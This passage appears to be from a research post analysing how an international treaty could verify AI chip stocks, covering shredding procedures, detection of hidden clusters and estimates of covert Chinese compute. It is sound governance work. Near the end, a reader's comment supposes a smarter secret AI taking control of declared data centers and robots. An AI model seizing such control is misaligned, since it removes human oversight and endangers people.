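
A chip regime with access to the makers' records would know the total number of chips they had made, the kind of figure both countries lacked. For Huawei's chips and most gaming cards, it would be in roughly the same position as the New Zealand police. If owners turned in a million gaming cards, officials would still know little about how many were left.

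### Buying uranium and destroying chemical weapons

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from dismantled Russian warheads, enough for roughly 20,000 weapons. Russian plants diluted it into reactor fuel, and American monitors checked the process. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. Russia earned about $17 billion from the deal, and the fuel produced around a tenth of American electricity for much of those two decades.

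The two countries could account very accurately for the uranium they traded, but Russia never had to declare its total stock. The purchase reduced the amount of weapons material in the world without establishing how much was left, and SIPRI still can't estimate that amount to within 100 tonnes.

A dangerous quantity of uranium also cost far less than a dangerous quantity of chips would. At that price, one significant quantity of HEU cost about $950,000, while 63,000 H100e at $15,000 each would cost about $945 million, roughly a thousand times as much. But American utilities burned the uranium as fuel, and the sanctioned project could likewise run the chips, so it would otherwise have spent much of the money on chips from Nvidia.

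The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the closest precedent for supervised destruction. Member states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verified the destruction of all of it. According to Scher and colleagues, members also declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. The United States did not finish until July 2023, eleven years after its final treaty deadline, partly because nerve agents are dangerous to handle. Destroying chips should go much faster because they don't pose that danger.

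Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy under inspection. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the government responsible. The inspectors had verified the destruction of what Syria declared, but Syria had not declared everything. Similarly, a certificate for 100,000 destroyed chips would prove that those chips no longer worked but would give no information about any others.

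### Destroying a chip so that others believe it

The draft treaty leaves the method of destruction to a later annex. A workable procedure could go like this:

1. **Identify the chip.** Inspectors compare the serial number on the board with the one stored in the chip and with the maker's ledger. A dead chip can't report its number, so they remove the cooler, read the markings on the package, and open a sample to check that the right silicon is inside.
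2. **Test it.** A short program measures the chip's speed and memory. This exposes relabeled cheap cards and determines the payment. If the chip doesn't respond, inspectors record that too.
3. **Destroy the processor and the memory.** A machine shreds the whole package into pieces too small to reuse. Drilling one hole through the processor could leave the high-bandwidth memory beside it intact, and a chipmaker short of memory might try to recover it.
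4. **Witness the work.** Inspectors from at least two rival governments keep the chip in sight from the test to the shredder, so that nobody can swap it for junk on the way. A camera records the same few meters.
5. **Record it.** The certificate lists the serial number, test result, date, place and witnesses. Both governments keep a copy.
6. **Remove it from the books.** Only then does the book inventory fall by one. If the owner receives a replacement, the accountants add its serial number on the same day.

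Servers also contain drives with customers' data, which the owner should remove before inspectors arrive.

Scher and colleagues' draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Owners could not destroy chips unsupervised or salvage their parts without permission. This strictness is reasonable because "broken" often describes the server or the board rather than the processor. Most of the machines that ByteDance pulled from its stalled job had no defective chips, and a skilled repair shop can sometimes make one working card out of two broken ones. Owners should still be able to send a faulty card for repair, as long as the repair center is a monitored site and the card remains in the official count.

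The rule matters mainly because owners could claim so many losses. If 9% of 20 million chips failed each year, owners would report 1.8 million losses. If the true rate were only 0.8%, the replacement rate for Delta's H100s, and the regime accepted claims up to 9% without asking for the remains, about 160,000 claims would be genuine and owners could write off another 1.64 million working chips each year. Counting each chip as one H100e, that is 26 significant quantities of 63,000. A dishonest government would need to falsify only 3.5% of the 1.8 million claims to hide one significant quantity.

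Requiring owners to hand over the remains of failed chips would create a large but manageable job. If 1.8 million chips failed each year, inspectors would have to watch almost 5,000 being destroyed every day. At one minute per chip, eleven shredding lines running eight hours a day could keep up. If the failure rate were 0.8%, one line would be enough.

An owner could still cheat by handing in a worthless board with a genuine chip's label. Opening every package would slow the work, but inspectors could open a random sample. If 3.5% of the chips handed in were fakes, opening 85 chosen at random from the whole year's scrap would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. As with the inventory checks, inspectors should sample each large site separately. They should also investigate any owner whose chips seem to fail much faster than everyone else's.

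## How much undeclared compute could stay hidden

Buybacks and shredding only deal with chips that people hand in. To find a working cluster that its owner is hiding, a regime has to look for the electricity, cooling, equipment and staff the cluster needs. How well this works depends mostly on the cluster's size.

### Power and heat

Epoch AI estimates that 15 million H100e of chips draw about 10 gigawatts, or 667 watts per H100e. An H100 alone can draw 700 watts, so this figure seems to cover little besides the chips. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.45 kilowatts. Huawei's chips need more, about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e at the Horinger data center, where about 170 megawatts supply 81,000 H100e.

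| Hidden stock | At Epoch AI's average | H100s in servers | Huawei Ascends, as at Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 7 MW | 15 MW | 21 MW |
| 100,000 H100e | 67 MW | 145 MW | 210 MW |
| 1 million H100e | 670 MW | 1,450 MW | 2,100 MW |

Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* puts Meta's data center at Eagle Mountain, a recent American site, at 151,000 H100e on 133 megawatts, or about 880 watts per H100e. That places it between the first two columns of figures.

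A medium-sized factory might use 7 megawatts, so a cluster of 10,000 H100e would not stand out on a national grid. A million H100e would need the output of a large power station.

Nearly all of this power ends up as heat, which usually leaves the building through outdoor cooling units like those Cottier and Bye counted at Horinger. Epoch AI notes that some cooling methods leave no clear sign outside, though this is rare at modern sites. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, power estimates based on cooling can be wrong by a factor of two, and Epoch AI's survey can miss sites below 100 megawatts.

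A 100-megawatt site could hold about 150,000 H100e at the average ratio of compute to power, 69,000 H100e if it used H100s, or 48,000 H100e if it used Ascends. A significant quantity of 63,000 H100e would need between 42 and 132 megawatts, depending on the chips, so a violator could fit that much into a single site that a public survey might miss. Intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts than public surveys do. Scher and colleagues think images have some use for clusters down to about 1,000 H100e.

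Public surveys are also far from complete, even for sites that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI added 11 sites to its survey between early August and September 2026, but the survey still covered less than half of the world's AI computing power.

Satellite images are more useful for checking a declaration. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with what companies and officials had published about them, and found that the visible construction did not match the official timelines. An inspector could use the same comparison to question a building declared as a warehouse if images showed forty cooling units on its roof.

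Thermal images can show that a facility is running, but not what its computers are doing. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The mine gives off heat much as an AI data center would, so inspectors would have to go inside to tell the two apart.

A hidden hall inside a known site is harder to spot. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of about 2,000 uranium centrifuges, previously unknown to outsiders, at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex that satellites had photographed for decades.

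Electricity records have a similar weakness, because a large industrial customer could mask the computers' power use. A utility would notice a new customer using 67 megawatts, and could probably pick out an office building using 1 megawatt, enough for about 700 H100s in servers. But an aluminum smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws around 800 megawatts. If its managers cooperated, 67 megawatts of computers could run there and raise its electricity use by only 8%. The AI Futures Project's worst case for Plan A is a covert Chinese project built under a hydroelectric dam, where it could take power before the grid operator metered it.

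### Paperwork and people

Documents can reveal much smaller clusters than images can. Chinese planning papers described 39 data centers that would use about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, an average of about 2,900 per site, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Operators in Xinjiang and Qinghai had named the H100 and H200 in their permit applications. These were plans, so they don't prove that the chips arrived.

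The operators had little reason to lie to their local authorities, whereas a secret project would file false papers or none. The project would still have to buy transformers, chillers, network switches and optical cable, so investigators could look for buyers of this equipment who have declared no data center. This should work down to about 1,000 H100e. Below that, the orders resemble those of any company with a server room.

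Another approach is to work backward from AI companies' activity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* presents two estimates, one that counts the chips China has obtained and one based on how much computing power its models need for training and use. If the first estimate is larger than the second, the extra chips could be in a secret project, but both estimates are much too rough to reveal a missing 63,000 H100e.

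People can expose a cluster of any size. Suppose a secret project needs N people for t years, and each has an independent chance p of exposing it in a given year. Then

chance of staying secret = (1 − p)<sup>N × t</sup>

If each of 500 people has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing the project, it has an 8% chance of staying secret for five years. If each person's annual chance is 0.01%, the project has a 78% chance of staying secret. Nobody knows the right value, but it would be lower for vetted officials in a country that imprisons leakers' relatives than for contractors who can collect a reward and move abroad.

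The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections as one way to verify what developers are doing, since protected employees could confirm or contradict their employers' claims. If a country were determined to cheat, foreign intelligence services would have to recruit informants there instead. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more valuable because it will flood other channels with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure.

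The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power that don't depend on another government's cooperation.

A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections need access but no new technology. Under a challenge inspection, one government can demand a visit to any site it suspects. This works for clusters of any size, but only if somebody knows the address and the visit happens quickly. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers of roughly 130 kilograms each, which fewer than a dozen trucks could carry. The cooling and power equipment would take much longer to remove, so a hall emptied of servers could still be good evidence.

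Governments may also hesitate to ask for an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. A chip regime could reduce this problem by making short-notice visits routine.

### A state and a private holder

All these methods work better against a company or criminal group than against a government. Suppose five independent methods each have a 20% chance of exposing a secret cluster in a year. The chance that at least one exposes it is 67% in one year (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) and 96% over three years. A private group would face all five because its own government would be looking for it.

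A government that is hiding chips also controls the electricity records, the permits and the police. If only foreign satellites and spies can still find the chips, the yearly chance of detection falls to 36%, and the chance over three years falls to 74%. The 20% figures are illustrative, but the chance would also fall with other values because the state can disable several detection methods at once.

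A private group could perhaps keep a few thousand H100e hidden for some years. Buying 2,000 H100s would cost about $30–52 million, and they would draw 3 megawatts. Megaspeed, a private firm, has 50,000 chips unaccounted for on paper, but nobody has shown that they are running together at a secret site.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still concludes that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances. This conclusion supports using several imperfect methods together, but it does not establish how many chips a government could hide. The AI Futures Project tried to estimate that number for China.

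### Plan A's estimate

In Plan A's model of covert projects, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that the Chinese government begins diverting chips a year before it signs a deal, and that it does so as competently as the United States carries out Plan A's policies. Timewell's *AI 2040 Forecast Explained* (2026) reports that Halstead led the modeling and that the AI Futures Project was still updating its supplements in late September.

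The median was about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of detection. It is so large because the scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, almost five times the estimated stock in late 2026. Taking 200 million as the total, the median is 0.75%. The same percentages of other stocks are:

| Share hidden | 200 million H100e (scenario, 2029) | 42 million (late 2026) | 20 million (end of 2025) |
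|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 42,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 315,000 | 150,000 |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 590,000 | 280,000 |

The 1.5 million figure therefore does not apply to a deal signed now. It equals about three-quarters of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, and China could hardly hide that much while its companies kept serving their customers.

Applying the percentages to today's stock is more reasonable, but the true share could be higher, because most existing chips were sold before Plan A's tracking policies and their records are worse than the model assumes. It could also be lower, because a government that had to sign next month would not have a year to prepare.

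The model's range is a share of the world's computing power, not China's. If China has about 10% of the world's computing power, hiding 1.4% of the world total, the top of the range, would mean hiding 14% of its own. American auditors would then have access to only 86% of China's computing power. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats the range as a share of China's chips when he writes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of them were in sites it could audit.

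Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved about 3% of the world's stock into China by the end of 2025, more than twice the top of Plan A's range. But that estimate counts every smuggled chip, including those that ordinary companies now use in visible data centers. Plan A's estimate covers only what a secret project could hold once both governments are inspecting and have the makers' records. Its range is also a share of a total stock ten times larger, 200 million H100e. The same 660,000 smuggled H100e would be 0.3% of that, well inside the range.

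### An estimate for the existing stock

The estimate below is for the end of 2025, the latest date with usable figures for each part of the stock. It assumes that China and the United States both take part, that inspectors have the makers' ledgers, and that an amnesty and two years of searching have already accounted for the easy cases. "Hidden" means still working and not yet found. The shares are judgments, since nobody has run such a search.

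| Category | Stock (millions of H100e) | Share hidden: low, middle, high | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest American owners | 14.2 | 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.2% | 1,000 | 7,000 | 28,000 |
| Other owners outside China | 4.2, 3.8, 2.9 | 0.2%, 1%, 3% | 8,000 | 38,000 | 86,000 |
| Lawful foreign chips in China | 0.6 | 1%, 5%, 15% | 6,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Smuggled chips in China | 0.29, 0.66, 1.6 | 10%, 25%, 50% | 29,000 | 165,000 | 800,000 |
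| Huawei's Ascends | 0.7 | 2%, 10%, 30% | 14,000 | 70,000 | 210,000 |
| Gaming cards in server halls | Not in the total | See below | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 20 | | 59,000 | 320,000 | 1,264,000 |

The estimated share of chips that could stay hidden is low for the largest American owners because they keep good records and their government wants an accurate count. Their hidden chips would mostly be stolen or falsely recorded as scrap. The share is higher for smaller owners, which have resold more hardware and kept worse records.

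Legal foreign chips in China appear in the makers' ledgers, but a government could order their owners to report some as broken. Smuggled chips get the highest shares because their paperwork is already false. Ascends get lower shares because their makers know where they sent the chips, but foreign inspectors would depend heavily on Chinese records.

The row for gaming cards assumes that buyers have gathered 3,000, 30,000 or 150,000 cards in undeclared server halls, and counts three cards as one H100e. It leaves out cards in homes.

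The table counts smuggled chips only in China, because they could otherwise be counted twice, as missing in Malaysia and as undeclared in China. A higher smuggling estimate therefore reduces the estimated stock of other owners outside China. The table counts chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia under their Malaysian owner.

The middle estimate, 320,000 H100e, is 1.6% of the stock, or about five significant quantities. The low and high totals are 0.3% and 6.3% of the stock. They assume that every category turns out well or badly at once, so the range between them is wider than an 80% interval would be if the errors were independent. But the errors are partly linked, since a Chinese government that wanted to hide Ascend chips would also protect the holders of smuggled chips.

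The estimate for smuggled chips affects the total most. Varying only that estimate gives a total of 184,000 to 955,000 H100e, while varying only the estimate for Ascends gives 264,000 to 460,000. For smuggled chips, the number smuggled matters slightly more than the share that stays hidden. With the hidden share fixed at 25%, varying the number smuggled gives 72,000 to 400,000 hidden H100e. With the number fixed at 660,000, varying the hidden share gives 66,000 to 330,000.

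Checking a random sample of chips from Nvidia's ledger would therefore probably improve the estimate more than any satellite.

If the hidden amount has grown as fast as the world's stock, the middle estimate for late 2026 is about 670,000 H100e. This estimate is less reliable because Huawei's output has grown faster than the world total and nobody has a good figure for smuggling in 2026.

The three groups of AI chips in China account for 265,000 (range 49,000 to 1.1 million) of the 320,000 H100e. That is 1.3% of the world's stock, near the top of Plan A's range, partly because the existing stock has poor records and partly because the table counts all hidden chips, while Plan A's model covers only those in one organized project. Many of the 265,000 would belong to companies that didn't want to declare them. A government could demand those chips, but each company it approached would increase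 the number of people who knew about the project.

The table reflects American worries more than Chinese ones. The low shares for American owners would no longer make sense if the American government were the violator. Just 1% of the five largest owners' stock is 142,000 H100e, more than two significant quantities.

### What the hidden chips could train

At the optimistic rate of 3.16×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per H100e each year, a project that managed to gather these chips and connect them could do the following:

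| Holder | H100e | FLOP in one year | Time for a 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private group | 2,000 | 6×10<sup>25</sup> | 8 years |
| China, low estimate | 49,000 | 1.5×10<sup>27</sup> | 4 months |
| China, middle estimate | 265,000 | 8.4×10<sup>27</sup> | 3 weeks |
| China, high estimate | 1.1 million | 3.5×10<sup>28</sup> | 5 days |

The last column uses a training run the size of Grok 4's. Newer models may have taken more compute, but their developers have not published comparable figures. Spreading the chips over several sites would slow training, and a real project would also need compute for experiments and failed runs. A government with the middle estimate of hidden compute could still complete a run of that size within months. A private group could not, although its 2,000 H100e could exceed MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in six days.

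Matching the sanctioned project would be much harder. OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, nearly seven times the middle estimate for China. A sanctioned project with 10 million H100e would have about 38 times that estimate.

One reader's comment in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* puts the training behind Agent-5, the fictional superintelligence in the AI 2027 scenario, at 4×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. That is 80 times the size of Grok 4's run. China's hidden chips would take 4.8 years to do this much training under the middle estimate and about 14 months under the high one. The number comes from fiction, and nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would really take, but it is a useful test of what hidden chips could do.

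### The dispute over covert projects

In Plan A's model, a covert Chinese project reaches superintelligence around 2044. One critic found it baffling that the project would need more than ten years, since the scenario's pause begins in 2030, only a year before the leading companies would have reached superintelligence.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100e, while the declared projects have about 200 million, half of them used for AI research. The secret project therefore has one two-hundredth of their research computing power. If progress were proportional to computing power, it would need 200 years to match one year of the declared projects' work. The model's figure of about 14 years must already include a large allowance for the secret project's staff, its methods and what it can learn from others.

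Critics think it should get even more. Plan A would make AI research public, so a secret project could read the same papers as everyone else. The plan tries to limit this advantage by slowing the development of better algorithms and having declared projects improve mainly by adding chips, which don't leak. One reader asked what would stop a secret project from developing the algorithms everyone else had agreed to avoid. The plan has no direct way to prevent this, so it relies on the shortage of chips to slow the work.

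A sudden breakthrough would be worse. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* considers whether a secret project could find a more brainlike design and scale it up. It argues that large, abrupt improvements that work with far less computing power than the frontier uses have been rare, and that Plan A gives no particular reason to expect more of them. That is a fair argument about the average year, but one such breakthrough at any point in a ten-year regime would be enough for the regime to fail.

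In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed restricting AI research to cleared scientists, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. Another objected that the two governments could probably build larger and better-informed secret projects than anyone else. If both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run many superintelligent systems on a modest number of hidden chips without the other knowing.

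The AI Futures Project's staff disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they still describe the model as very uncertain. They think other governments would probably detect a project with 500,000 H100e, but they are more confident in their later claim that lie detectors and better monitoring would rule out such a project by 2040.

Some readers think the concern about hidden compute is excessive. One estimated a more than 70% chance that spies would find a covert project, and expected GPUs to break after about five years with no way to replace them. This reader also argued that a secret AI would be of little military use until its owner built factories, robots or drones, which other countries would notice and could bomb.

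The argument about spies is the strongest of these. A state project needs hundreds of people for years, and even a small chance of exposure per person adds up. The argument about broken chips is weak, because a project with 500,000 chips would lose only about 4,000 a year at the 0.8% replacement rate for Delta's H100s.

The argument about factories is good for conventional military power but weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factories. The same reader also saw a problem with it under Plan A, which would fill the world with declared data centers and robots. A smarter secret AI might try to take control of some of them instead of waiting for its owner to build more.

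A complete halt would avoid this risk but would make a small hidden stock more valuable. A member of the Plan A team points out that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give little advantage over declared projects that keep growing. If the world had dismantled its chip factories, the same GPUs might put their owner ahead after ten years of secret research.

One reader also doubted that China or the United States would cheat, since a government willing to accept such a deal would be afraid of AI. Another replied that each side would gain an advantage by slightly exceeding whatever limit they agreed on. Governments that fear AI would choose a lower limit, but they would still be tempted to exceed it.

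The speed of detection matters as much as its likelihood. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that Plan A builds a huge stock of declared chips that could produce very rapid progress if the deal collapsed. To deter violations, Plan A would put each country's data centers within the other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Their chips would also need regular permission from the other side to keep running. Forethought first questions whether either government would detect a violation quickly and reliably enough to act in time.

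Whether a country could finish a training run on hidden chips before being discovered depends on the size of the run and the number of chips. Suppose a state project has the illustrative 36% chance of being exposed each year. If China gathered the middle estimate of 265,000 H100e, it would have a 97% chance of finishing a run the size of Grok 4's undetected, because the run would take only three weeks. Its chance of finishing the 4×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP run undetected would be about 12%, or 60% with the high estimate of 1.1 million H100e.
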